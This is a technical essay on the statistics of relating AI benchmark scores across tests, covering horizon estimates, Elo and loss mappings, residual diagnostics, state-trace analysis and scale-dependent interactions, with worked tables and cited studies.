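A horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR measures it with tasks of limited length. The longest takes a person 30 hours, and very few take more than 16. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 18 points on Epoch AI's index.

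More long tasks help narrow the interval around a horizon estimate. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The estimates also shifted, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise, so an analyst shouldn't plot horizons from the old and new suites together.

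An analyst who includes the strongest models should enter their horizons as "at least 16 hours" and use censored regression. The analyst could instead map to the 80% horizon, which stays within the range of the tasks for longer. Under a logistic curve with slope $\beta$, the 50% horizon is $2^{1.39/\beta}$ times the 80% horizon, or 5 times if $\beta$ is 0.6. The two predictions for Mythos Preview differ by a factor of 7.3, which corresponds to a slope of 0.48. Converting one horizon into the other with an assumed slope would have the same problem as METR's shortcut.

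A predicted horizon also applies only to tasks like METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compares index-based predictions with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the reported task lengths were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, and the predictions were 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI length already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Part of the gap may arise because METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows the work can be much faster. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so someone who needs horizons for real work should fit a separate line to data from that work.

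### Ratings

Ratings from head-to-head contests usually follow the Elo system, which came from chess. A player with rating $R$ is expected to beat an opponent with rating $R_0$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R - R_0)/400}}$$

The logit, or log-odds, of winning is $0.00576\,(R - R_0)$, so it increases linearly with the rating $R$, and each 400-point gain multiplies the odds by ten. If every question in a benchmark behaved like an opponent with the same rating, a model that scored 50% would reach 64% after gaining 100 rating points.

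In practice the analyst has to estimate the slope $b$, because questions vary in difficulty, which makes the curve gentler, and because chatbot ratings come from users' votes, which may reward style as well as correct answers. The mapping is then the sigmoid $\sigma(a + bR)$, rescaled to run between the chance score and the reachable maximum.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful in the Elo system. If the site that publishes the ratings adds 50 points to every model's rating, the constant $a$ has to change even though the models are the same.

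Epoch AI leaves Elo-style benchmarks out of its index because its equation needs scores between 0 and 1. Converting each rating into an expected win rate against a fixed reference model can get around this. Changing the reference shifts every logit by the same amount, so it doesn't affect a straight-line fit on the logit scale. It does affect a least-squares fit to the win rates themselves, because models far above or below the reference all have win rates close to 1 or 0.

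### Loss

A language model's loss on a text is the average of $-\log(\text{probability})$ over the tokens (words or pieces of words), where the probability is what the model gave to each token that came next. Lower loss is better. Loss varies smoothly even among small models that score at chance on every benchmark, so developers can use a curve from loss to accuracy to forecast a large model's score from small training runs.

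For an answer that must match the key exactly, probability theory supplies the curve. If the answer has $n$ tokens and the model's average loss on them is $\ell$, the chance of producing all of them is

$$P = e^{-n\ell}$$

With 20 tokens, a loss of 0.4 gives a score of 0.03%. Halving the loss three times raises the score to 1.8%, then 13.5%, then 36.8%. On a plot, the benchmark score seems to stay flat and then rise sharply, although the formula has no threshold.

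Usually the loss comes from general text and the accuracy from a separate benchmark, so the formula no longer applies directly. Three shapes are then natural candidates, where $L$ is the loss, $c$ the chance score and $u$ the reachable maximum:

- an exponential, $B = c + k e^{-\gamma L}$, which has a floor but no ceiling
- a sigmoid, $B = c + (u-c)\,\sigma(a - bL)$, which has both
- a line that is flat at chance and then rises, $B = c + d\max(0,\ L_0 - L)$, where $L_0$ is the loss at the bend

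Scores from weak models aren't enough to tell the three curves apart. In the table, the sigmoid is the true curve for a four-option test, but the other two curves also pass through the points for two of the three weakest models.

| Loss | Sigmoid | Exponential | Flat, then rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 26.3% | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| 2.8 | 28.6% | 28.5% | 28.6% |
| 2.6 | 33.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| 2.4 | 45.2% | 48.0% | 39.3% |
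| 2.2 | 62.5% | 84.2% | 44.7% |
| 2.0 | 79.8% | 178% | 50.1% |

The exponential stays close to the sigmoid at first because the lower tail of a sigmoid is nearly exponential. It then overshoots and finally predicts an impossible score. The bent line undershoots, and it seems to show a threshold at a loss of about 2.9 that the true curve doesn't have. A developer whose largest model has a loss of 2.6 could justify using any of the three curves, but their forecasts for a loss of 2.2 range from 45% to 84%.

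The sigmoid is the safest default if the forecast goes far above chance, because it is the only one of the three curves that stays within both limits. The exponential is adequate while scores stay in the lower part of the range. A developer whose models all score near chance can also record the probability each model assigns to the correct answer, which can rise well before the model starts to choose that answer.

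Losses per token are comparable only between models that are tested on the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way. A model with longer tokens has fewer of them to predict, so its loss per token tends to be higher even if it predicts the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text removes this difference. It doesn't correct for training that comes after the model has learned to predict text, such as practice at solving problems. That training can raise a benchmark score a great deal while the loss on general text stays the same or gets worse. A curve fitted to models before this later training will therefore underpredict their scores after it.

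## Checking whether one curve fits all the models

A plot that mixes models from before and after such later training has two bands of points, and no single curve describes both. A better functional form doesn't help, although the large residuals are easy to mistake for those of a badly chosen curve.

Suppose one model scores 60% on A and 50% on B, and another scores 70% on A and 40% on B. Every rising curve predicts that the second model will do at least as well on B as the first. Logits, probits and all other rising transformations keep the models in the same order on each axis, so changing the scale can't remove the reversal. If the reversal is larger than the noise in the scores, no rising curve fits both models.

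| Residuals | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| bend smoothly with the A score, in every group of models | wrong curve or wrong limits | another functional form |
| differ between groups of models at the same A score | a second ability, or differences in testing or marking | separate curves, or a second predictor |
| scatter widely at every A score, with no visible groups | several abilities, or noisy tests | more questions, or wider error margins |

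### Colouring the residuals

The quickest check is to plot the residuals against A and colour the points by developer, then by training method, model size and test setup. If the curve is wrong, the residuals bend the same way in every colour. If a second ability affects the scores, points of one colour tend to lie above those of another at the same A score.

Models in a small group can all fall on the same side of the curve by luck. Suppose six of twelve models lie above the curve, and four of the twelve come from one developer. If the developer makes no difference, all four will still be above the curve 3% of the time. An analyst who looks at ten unrelated pairs of benchmarks has about one chance in four of seeing this at least once. Shuffling the developer labels many times and recalculating the gap between groups each time gives a better idea of how unusual the real gap is.

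To measure the gap, the analyst can give each group $g$ its own constant:

$$\operatorname{logit}(B) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(A) + \gamma_g + \varepsilon$$

If two groups have eight models each and similar A scores, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, the estimated gap between the groups has a standard error of 0.2 logits, or about 5 percentage points in the middle of the range. Testing whether the groups also have different slopes takes many more models, as does testing for a bend in the curve.

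### A smooth curve that holds in neither group

The comparison only works over the range of A scores that the groups share. The eight models below come from two developers, X and Y. The logit line for each developer's models has a slope of exactly 0.5.

| | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on A | 18% | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% | 82% | 88% |
| Score on B | 15% | 18% | 22% | 27% | 56% | 62% | 68% | 73% |

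A single logit line through all eight models has a slope of 0.88 and an R-squared of 0.94, a fit most analysts would accept. But if developer X's next model scores 73% on A, that line predicts 57% on B, while a line through only X's models predicts 38%.

The residuals fall steadily through X's models, jump by 0.8 logits between X4 and Y1, and then fall steadily again. This pattern suggests that X and Y may need separate curves, but a single curve with a steep stretch between 50% and 62% would also produce it. Both tests rank all eight models in the same order, so the rankings don't rule out a single curve. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a model from X that is as strong as Y's, or one from Y that is as weak as X's.

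Pooling old and new models has a similar effect. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with sparse data from a wide range of dates show higher correlations, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task. Scores that fall in a tight band across several years of models may therefore be weak evidence of how two tests relate among this year's models.

### State-trace analysis

Psychologists have a method for this problem, called state-trace analysis, that doesn't assume a formula for the curve. Donald Bamber introduced it in 1979 to test whether one hidden quantity could explain performance on two tasks. The researcher plots performance on one task against performance on the other, with one point per experimental condition, and looks at the shape the points make. *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) distinguishes four outcomes: a single curve that only rises or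 only falls, a single curve that changes direction, two separate curves, and a scatter that fills an area.

As a single hidden quantity varies, performance on the two tasks traces out a curve, as in the derivation of the mapping from link functions. This holds for any continuous link functions, provided that no two values of the quantity give the same point. If performance on both tasks also rises with the quantity, the curve can only rise, so no two conditions can rank in opposite orders on the two tasks.

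*State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* (Titz, 2025) adapts the method to people who differ naturally, which is closer to the situation with AI models. Travel distance and travel time, for example, are strongly correlated, but one traffic jam can make a shorter trip take longer, so they can't be the same quantity. In a small example with two questionnaire items, Titz moves one point sideways past another, which reverses their order on one item. A single rising curve can no longer fit the points, but the correlation only drops from 0.96 to 0.89. A high correlation between two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that one curve fits all the models.

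Rank correlations are a more relevant check for this method, since rescaling the axes doesn't change them. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. If scores follow a joint bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that the two benchmarks put about 23% of model pairs in opposite orders. Many of these models probably have scores so close that noise could have reversed their order.

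A single curve in a state-trace analysis doesn't prove that there is only one ability. Ashby and Bamber show that a model with two varying quantities can produce any of the four outcomes, including a single rising curve. For example, if every developer improves coding and mathematics at the same pace, the two skills will look like one until some developer concentrates on just one of them.

A reversal can occur even when only one quantity varies. Ashby and Bamber give the example of sorting objects by two features. One task depends only on the first feature, so performance improves steadily as people pay more attention to it. The other task needs both features equally, so performance improves until attention is evenly split and then gets worse. Plotting the second task's scores against the first's gives a curve that rises and then falls, although only attention varies. For most benchmarks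 it is reasonable to assume that more ability never lowers the score, and under that assumption a reversal is evidence of a second dimension.

### Which reversals are larger than noise

For two models that each answer $n$ questions and get shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ right, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A reversal is convincing only if the two models' scores differ by several standard errors on both tests. If the tests really rank the models the same way, at least one of the observed differences has the wrong sign, so the strength of the evidence depends on the difference that is smaller relative to its standard error.

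When results for each question are available, a more precise comparison uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models got right. Suppose two models score 80% and 70% on a 200-question test. The difference is 2.3 standard errors by the formula above. If the first model alone solved 30 questions and the second alone solved 10, this method gives a difference of $(30-10)/\sqrt{30+10}$, or 3.2 standard errors.

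A plot with 20 models has 190 pairs, so a few reversals will look convincing by chance. To test all the pairs together, the analyst can find the scores closest to the observed ones that rank the models in the same order on both benchmarks, then simulate new results from those scores to see how large the reversals would be from noise alone. With enough questions, almost any two benchmarks would fail this test, so the size of the reversals matters more than their existence. If they amount to 2 points and the mapping only has to be accurate to within 5, one curve is good enough.

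### ProactBench's three stages

We can try these checks on published numbers from *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures whether AI models act on needs that a user has implied but not stated. It scored 16 models at 624 points in 198 scripted conversations. The Emergent stage, early in a conversation, requires an inference from one detail, and the Critical stage requires combining several. In the Recovery stage, the user signals that the task is finished, and the model has to add something useful based on an earlier detail.

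They converted each model's pass rates to logits, placed each of the three stages on the horizontal axis at its average logit across models, and joined each model's three points with a line. The lines were not parallel, as they would have been if the models differed only in one overall ability that counted equally at every stage.

| Model | Critical | Recovery | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
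| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 37.2% | 1.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 64.4% | 7.4% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.6% | 18.3% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5% | 6.8% | 0.0 |

Across all 16 models, the drop from Critical to Recovery had a standard deviation of 0.76 logits. Random variation in the pass counts would produce only about 0.36, so most of the spread between models isn't due to noise.

However, lines that aren't parallel don't rule out a single curve. If one stage separates weak and strong models more sharply than another, the drop changes with ability, even though every model lies on the same logit line with a slope other than 1. That could explain why Qwen2.5-7B, a weak model, has no drop. It can't explain reversals, such as Kimi-K2.6 beating DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 13.8 points on Critical but losing to it by 10.9 points on Recovery, with each difference at least 3 standard errors.

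The sixteen models form 120 pairs, so the chance that noise alone would produce a reversal this clear somewhere in the data is at most 120 times the chance for one pair, or 14%. Kimi-K2.6 and o4-mini also rank in opposite orders on the two scores, with gaps of 4.3 standard errors on Critical and 2.7 on Recovery. The evidence against a single rising curve is therefore fairly strong but not conclusive. Harfi and colleagues emphasise another reversal, in which Kimi-K2.6 scores below GPT-4o on Recovery, but that gap is only 1.5 points, about half a standard error.

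Harfi and colleagues also compared 24 styles of user, such as terse or argumentative. The models' lines across styles were roughly parallel within the Emergent and Recovery stages, but their slopes varied more within the Critical stage. The parallel lines on Recovery are weaker evidence than they seem, because each style has only about eight Recovery points per model. Harfi and colleagues added half a success and half a failure to each count, so a model with no passes gets a lower logit on styles with more scored points. Each style has the same number of scored points for every model, so the models' lines would partly move together even if the styles were equally difficult.

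The marking may also favor one developer's models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the marking criteria and judged the answers. On a sample of 50 conversations, with half credit for partial passes, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the next-best model on Recovery by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge. The lead shrank to 8.2 points when Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same answers, and to 5.0 points with Kimi-K2.6. If the residuals of one developer's models cluster, an analyst should check whether the judge comes from that developer before attributing the cluster to a second ability.

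### Pretraining and hospital images

Earlier work on image classifiers found both separate lines and wide scatter. Miller and colleagues studied classifiers on iWildCam, where the task is to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. They compared accuracy at the camera locations used in training with accuracy at new ones. Some classifiers learned only from these photographs, while others were pretrained, meaning they learned from ImageNet first. The pretrained models formed a separate line. On probit axes, R-squared was 0.88 for the 66 pretrained models and 0.54 for the 63 trained from scratch.

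Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied camera angles may have helped the pretrained models handle new locations. But pretraining doesn't always create a second line. On satellite images, where every photograph is taken from above, pretrained models scored higher on both tests but stayed on the same line as the others. On CIFAR-10 and a newer copy of it, ImageNet models stayed on the common line if they received further training on CIFAR-10, and otherwise formed a separate line closer to the diagonal. An analyst therefore can't know in advance which label will separate the models, and has to try several.

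The earlier example of tumour classifiers tested at a new hospital comes from a data set called Camelyon17. No label that Miller and colleagues tried explained the wide scatter in that example. The spread remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so it wasn't just luck in a single run. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't tighten the relationship either. Training on heavily altered copies of the images narrowed the spread but didn't remove it.

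Part of the cause may be that many images come from the same slide or hospital and resemble each other. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues filled a test set with altered copies of a few images, and the spread grew. Such resemblance makes reversals harder to judge, because if 10,000 test images contain only as much information as 100 independent ones, the standard error of an 80% score is 4 points instead of 0.4.

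The way a test is made can also create scatter. When Miller and colleagues added the simplest kind of random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the R-squared between models' accuracy on the clean and noisy images was 0.44. When the noise had the same statistical pattern as the images, the R-squared for the same models was 0.93.

### The moon shape

*Accuracy on the Curve* found a moon-shaped relationship between accuracy on majority and minority groups. This case is different because the points form a narrow band. The study trained 500 classifiers on each of several data sets, typically with 90% of the training images from the majority group and 10% from the minority group. In some data sets the background was misleading. For example, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so a classifier that relied on the background could do well on the majority group but fail on outdoor cats.

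Probit axes straightened the curve for data sets without a misleading clue, so the raw scale had caused the bend there. The curve stayed bent for data sets with a misleading clue. In a controlled experiment that kept the number of training images and the size of each group fixed, strengthening the clue made the curve bend more.

On the part of the bent curve that slopes downward, models that do better on the majority group do worse on the minority group. The two scores rank pairs of models there in opposite orders, so a test for reversals would reject a single rising curve. The models still lie close to one curve, so this rejection would not show that they scatter in two dimensions. Ashby and Bamber describe this kind of curve, which changes direction. An analyst who sees one should fit a curve that can fall as well as rise.

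The narrowness of the band is surprising, because it is easy to build a classifier that lies off the curve. Take two models on the curve and flip a biased coin for each image, using the first model with probability $p$ and the second otherwise. If the models score $(A_1, B_1)$ and $(A_2, B_2)$, the expected scores of the mixture are

$$\bigl(pA_1 + (1-p)A_2,\;\; pB_1 + (1-p)B_2\bigr)$$

As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along the straight line between the two models on raw axes. The two tests allow a classifier to score anywhere on that line, yet the trained models stay well away from it. The curve therefore reflects how models learn from these data, and models built differently might not follow it.

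Mixtures can also appear in plots of language models, for instance if a service sends some requests to a small model and the rest to a large one. On the logit curve where the odds on B are four ninths of the odds on A, one model might score 20% on A and 10% on B, and another 95% on A and 89% on B. A service that uses each model for a random half of the questions would score 57.5% on A and about 50% on B. The curve predicts 38% on B for that score on A, so the service has a residual of 12 points even though both of its models lie exactly on the curve.

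### Developers and domains in language-model scores

Language models usually depart only modestly from a single curve, and models from the same developer often depart in the same direction. Ho and colleagues looked for benchmarks on which their single capability score predicted poorly. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing software bugs, Claude models did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. They picked these two benchmarks out of 38 because the predictions failed there, so some of the pattern could be chance.

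Plotting GeoBench scores against SWE-bench scores would make the split between developers more obvious. Claude models score higher on SWE-bench than their overall ability suggests and lower on GeoBench, and both differences would push them below the curve. A curve fitted to all developers would then predict GeoBench scores that are too high for Claude and too low for Gemini.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reached a similar result without using developer names. It converted the scores to logits, filled in missing ones from similar models, and looked for weighted sums of benchmarks that captured as much of the variation as possible. The first sum gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half of it. The second gave positive weights to tests in which models operate computers or do office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very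 hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second sum were all from Anthropic, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. But the second sum was only borderline significant when compared with sums found in random data.

The post's author, like Ashby and Bamber, warns against inferring a single underlying ability from the dominant first sum. The sum could dominate because one skill helps with everything, or because developers work on many separate skills at once. Both would produce nearly the same scores today, but if the skills are separate and a developer stopped working on one, its models would leave the common curve on tests of that skill.

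Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores in their table of 84 models and found that two factors predicted them better than one or three. This is stronger evidence because the hidden scores weren't used in the fit. A single ability with a curved relationship to scores can also look like two factors, because the method adds up straight-line effects. But two factors did best on both the raw and the logit scales, so the choice of scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

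The first factor ranks models by overall strength. The second has long-context and coding tests at one end and web-search and competition-mathematics tests at the other, and it ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet above GPT-5.5. The second factor may partly reflect age, since the five models at its coding end date from 2024 and 2025, while the benchmarks at the other end include two mathematics competitions from 2026.

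The second factor is small on average. In the parts of the table with no missing scores, the first factor explained 78% to 90% of the variation and the second added 6 to 13 percentage points. The second factor's effect on a particular plot depends on where the two benchmarks fall on it. One curve may fit all the models well if both benchmarks are at the same end, but if they are at opposite ends, such as a coding test and a competition-mathematics test, the residuals are likely to split by developer or model type.

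### Using a second benchmark

If the groups have clearly different curves, the most accurate option is to fit each one separately, but few developers have enough models for that. Adding another benchmark as a predictor takes fewer models:

$$\operatorname{logit}(B) = \alpha + \beta_1 \operatorname{logit}(A_1) + \beta_2 \operatorname{logit}(A_2) + \varepsilon$$

The second benchmark should resemble B in a way the first doesn't. For example, if $A_1$ is a mathematics test and B involves fixing software, $A_2$ could be another coding test. Fitting the additional slope requires another five to ten models by the earlier rule of thumb, and the new model must have scores on both $A_1$ and $A_2$.

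State-trace analysis extends to this case. With three benchmarks, each model is a point in three-dimensional space. Ashby and Bamber show that if one quantity varies, the points lie on a curve. If two vary, the points lie on a surface, and if three or more vary, they can fill the space. Two predictors are therefore enough only if the points lie close to a surface. Residuals that still cluster by developer suggest that the points are not close to one.

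To see how much the grouping affects predictions, the analyst can leave out all of one developer's models, fit the curve to the rest, predict the missing scores, and repeat for each developer. If the error is much larger than when leaving out one model at a time, the curve's predictions rely on other models from the same developer. The larger error is then the one to quote when predicting scores for a developer that isn't on the plot yet.

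## Judging whether the mapping has stayed the same

Later models, like a new developer's models, can lie off a fitted curve, and the analyst then has to decide whether the relationship between the two benchmarks has changed. The choice of scale alone can determine the answer, even when the scores contain no noise.

### One set of scores, four trends

In the earlier example, every model's odds on B are four ninths of its odds on A. This relationship never changes as models improve, but the gap between the two scores can shrink, stay the same or grow, depending on how the analyst measures it.

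| Score on A | Score on B | Gap in points | Gap in logits | Gap in probits | Failures on B per failure on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 20 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 64% | 16 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 89.4% | 5.6 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 2.1 |
| 98% | 95.6% | 2.4 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 2.2 |

Measured in points, the gap between scores on A and B has almost closed. It has narrowed by about a third in probits and hasn't changed in logits. Measured by failure ratio, it has widened, because the weakest model fails 1.5 times as often on B as on A and the strongest fails 2.2 times as often. If B were a fresh copy of A with new questions, an analyst using points might report that overfitting to A was disappearing, while one using failure ratios might report that it was getting worse.

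A gap that stays constant in points can mislead in the opposite direction. Here B is always 5 points below A:

| Score on A | Score on B | Gap in logits | Failures on B per failure on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 75% | 0.29 | 1.25 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.75 | 2.0 |

The right measure depends on the question. A company that runs 1,000 tasks of each kind will see 50 more failures on B's kind whichever model it uses, so it can measure the difference in points. A researcher who asks whether B's extra difficulty affects strong models as much as weak ones needs a scale that measures ability, and neither points nor logits are certain to do that.

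### A break that the raw scale creates

Suppose one old model scores 50% on A and 15.9% on B, and another scores 84.1% on A and 50% on B. A straight line through these raw scores predicts that a new model scoring 97.7% on A will score 63.6% on B. If the new model actually scores 84.1% on B, about 20 points more than predicted, an analyst might suspect contamination or a new kind of training.

These are the scores from the earlier normal-curve example, where B was one unit harder than A and models differed only in ability. On the probit scale, all three models lie on one straight line, with no break. On the logit scale, the line through the old models predicts 89%, so the new model seems to fall 5 points short. Three analysts with the same data would therefore report that the new model did better than expected on B, as expected, or worse.

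We can't tell from the old models who is right, because the new one lies beyond both of them. A rising curve can be drawn through any points that rise from left to right, so any judgment about a model outside the old range always depends partly on the functional form. A sensible rule is to report a break only if the new score falls outside the range of predictions from all the plausible forms by more than the noise. In this example the three predictions run from 64% to 89%, so the new score of 84% is within the range, while a score of 97% would have been above it.

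### What no rescaling can change

Suppose earlier and later models each follow their own rising curve, and the two groups cover overlapping ranges of A scores. Some conclusions about the two groups then stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of scores, such as a switch to logits or probits.

| Verdict | Same on every order-preserving scale? |
|---|---|
| Both groups lie on one curve | yes |
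| Later models beat earlier ones on B at the same A score | yes |
| Earlier models lead at one A score, later models at another | yes |
| A given share of later models lies above the earlier curve | yes |
| The shift is worth 5 points, or 0.3 logits | no |
| The shift is larger for strong models than for weak ones | no |
| The two curves have equal slopes | no |
| The gap between A and B is closing | no |

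For example, suppose that among models scoring 60% on A, old ones get 40% on B and new ones get 35%, while among models scoring 90% on A, old ones get 70% on B and new ones get 80%. No rescaling can put both groups on one curve, or turn the difference between them into a constant shift, because the old models score higher on B than the new ones at 60% on A but lower at 90%.

If the later models' curve lies above the earlier models' curve everywhere, some rescaling of B makes the shift constant. The construction starts from any B score, $y_0$. At the A score where the earlier models get $y_0$, the later models get a higher score, $y_1$. At the A score where the earlier models get $y_1$, the later models get $y_2$, and so on. The new scale places these scores one unit apart. It can rise in any way between $y_0$ and $y_1$, and the same pairing of earlier and later models' scores then determines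 it on the later intervals. The later models are then exactly one unit ahead at every A score, even if their lead in points grew, shrank or fluctuated. A claim that the shift is constant or growing therefore means little until the analyst has justified the scale.

The size of a gap between two models depends on the scale, but its direction does not. Zhang and colleagues describe an outlier, a small model built on Llama-3.2-1B that scores 83% on BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and 48% on the hardest MATH problems. The best scores among other models with that base are 36% and 8%. The outlier is ahead on both tests on any scale. Its lead in points is larger on BBH (47, against 40 on MATH), but its lead in logits is larger on MATH (2.4, against 2.2 on BBH).

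Counting the models above a curve avoids the problem of size, because stretching the score axis would move the models and the curve together and leave the count unchanged. Zhang and colleagues judge the stability of their compute curves this way. On four of six benchmarks, the share of the next period's models below the old curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In the earliest comparison, too many later models lay above the curve on the hardest MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests instruction following. These counts still depend on the choice of a sigmoid, which helps determine where the old curve runs.

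### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Psychologists know this as a problem about interactions. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. If moving from test A to test B lowers weak models' scores more than strong models' scores, the choice of test interacts with the strength of the model.

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes a hypothetical experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. Recall drops more in one condition. This doesn't establish that forgetting is faster there, as a researcher would probably conclude, because recall only reflects how much information remains in memory, and nobody knows the curve that relates the two. Loftus draws four possible curves. Forgetting is faster in that condition under two of them, equally fast in both conditions under another, and slower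 under the last.

If the researcher knows only that the curve rises, they can safely interpret the interaction when the order of the conditions changes. Loftus points out that knowing the curve is S-shaped doesn't help, because such a curve steepens in one part and flattens in another. If the researcher knows that the curve flattens throughout the relevant range, a gap that stays constant or widens towards high scores must mean that the gap in the underlying quantity widens, and only a gap that narrows is ambiguous.

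In the earlier table with a constant 5-point gap, all scores are above 50%, where both the logistic and the normal link functions flatten, so the gap in ability widens under either. In the other table, the gap in scores shrinks from 20 points to 2.4, and we can't tell from the scores whether the gap in ability shrinks too.

With three groups of models, order alone can sometimes rule out a constant shift even if no group ever overtakes another. Loftus gives a table of numbers for this test, known as double cancellation. Here they stand for the B scores of three generations of models at three A scores:

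| Generation | 60% on A | 70% on A | 80% on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Middle | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Oldest | 10% | 35% | 55% |

No rescaling of B makes the shifts between generations constant. If one did, a model's position on the rescaled B would be the sum of one number for its generation and one for its A score. The newest generation at 70% on A beats the middle one at 80%, by 70% to 65% on B. The middle generation at 60% beats the oldest at 70%, by 45% to 35%. Adding these two inequalities and cancelling the common terms implies that the newest generation at 60% beats the oldest at 80%, but it scores 50% against 55%. Two of these differences are only 5 points, about one standard error on a test of 200 questions, so in practice each combination of generation and A score would need a longer test or an average over several models.

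Researchers often overlook the problem. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) classified 66 significant interactions from the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*. Only four could not be removed by any rescaling. Another 20 were removable, and 42 were borderline, meaning that the lines touched without crossing. The researchers also found no mention of the issue in the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they checked, and only four of the 100 students and academics who answered their questionnaire recognised a removable interaction.

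Two benchmark curves can seem to meet at 99% simply because the test no longer separates the models there. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against treating a comparison at chance or at the ceiling as evidence that two conditions are equal. They recommend matching the groups on the outcome first, and repeating the analysis with several plausible transformations. With paired scores, matching means comparing earlier and later models that have the same A score. Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to interactions that describe only the observed scores, such as the company's 50 extra failures.

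A formal test came much later. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) presents a statistical procedure for deciding whether an interaction is removable.

Economists run into the same difficulty with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. A contamination check that compares gains on a suspect test with gains on a clean one makes a similar assumption. Suppose the typical model improves from 60% to 95% on clean test A and from 40% to 89.4% on suspect test B. The score on B has risen 14 percentage points more than the score on A, which looks like the result of leaked questions, but both scores have risen by the same 2.5 logits.

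*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) concludes that parallel trends will depend on the scale in most settings where economists use the method. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) show that parallel trends hold on every scale only if the population splits into roughly two kinds of group: one in which treatment is as good as random, and one in which the distribution of untreated outcomes stays the same over time. AI models fit neither description, because developers don't release models before or after a benchmark at random, and scores rise from year to year. Roth and Sant'Anna also offer tests that can reject the claim that scale doesn't matter, but passing such a test doesn't prove the claim.

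### Effective robustness in points and in logits

Effective robustness, the residual in plots of image classifiers, mixes two scales. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) uses a straight line in logits as the baseline, with slope $w$ and intercept $b$, but measures the residual in percentage points. For a given baseline, switching to another order-preserving scale doesn't change the residual's sign, but it can change the relative sizes of residuals at different accuracies.

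For CIFAR-10 and its newer copy CIFAR-10.1, *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* estimated $w$ as 0.832 and $b$ as −0.474. The table uses that curve to show the effective robustness of a classifier that stays 0.3 logits above the baseline as it improves.

| Accuracy on old images | Baseline on new images | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.4% | 6.3 points |
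| 90% | 79.5% | 4.5 points |
| 95% | 87.8% | 2.9 points |
| 98% | 94.1% | 1.5 points |

The advantage seems to shrink by three quarters in percentage points, although it is constant in logits. Comparisons between classifiers can also reverse. A 5-point residual at 80% is larger in points than a 3-point residual at 95%, but smaller in logits (0.23 versus 0.32).

This bears on the paper's main 2021 finding, which concerns pretrained classifiers that were fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Partway through fine-tuning, the classifiers were well above the baseline. By the end, they had returned to it on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, even though their accuracy had risen on both the old and the new images. Classifiers trained from scratch never rose noticeably above the baseline.

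Measuring in points rather than logits could explain some of the decline, but not a return to zero. On the paper's curve for ImageNet, a classifier with 85% accuracy and a constant advantage of 0.2 logits would still be 3.5 points above the baseline on ImageNetV2. Sampling error on 10,000 images is about 0.4 points, so such an advantage would be easy to see. The advantage therefore seems to disappear on ImageNetV2 on both scales. The timing of its peak is less certain. The same advantage in logits equals fewer points as accuracy rises, so the peak comes earlier in points than in logits. The paper also ranks pretraining methods by their highest effective robustness in points, which is fair only if the peaks occur at similar accuracies.

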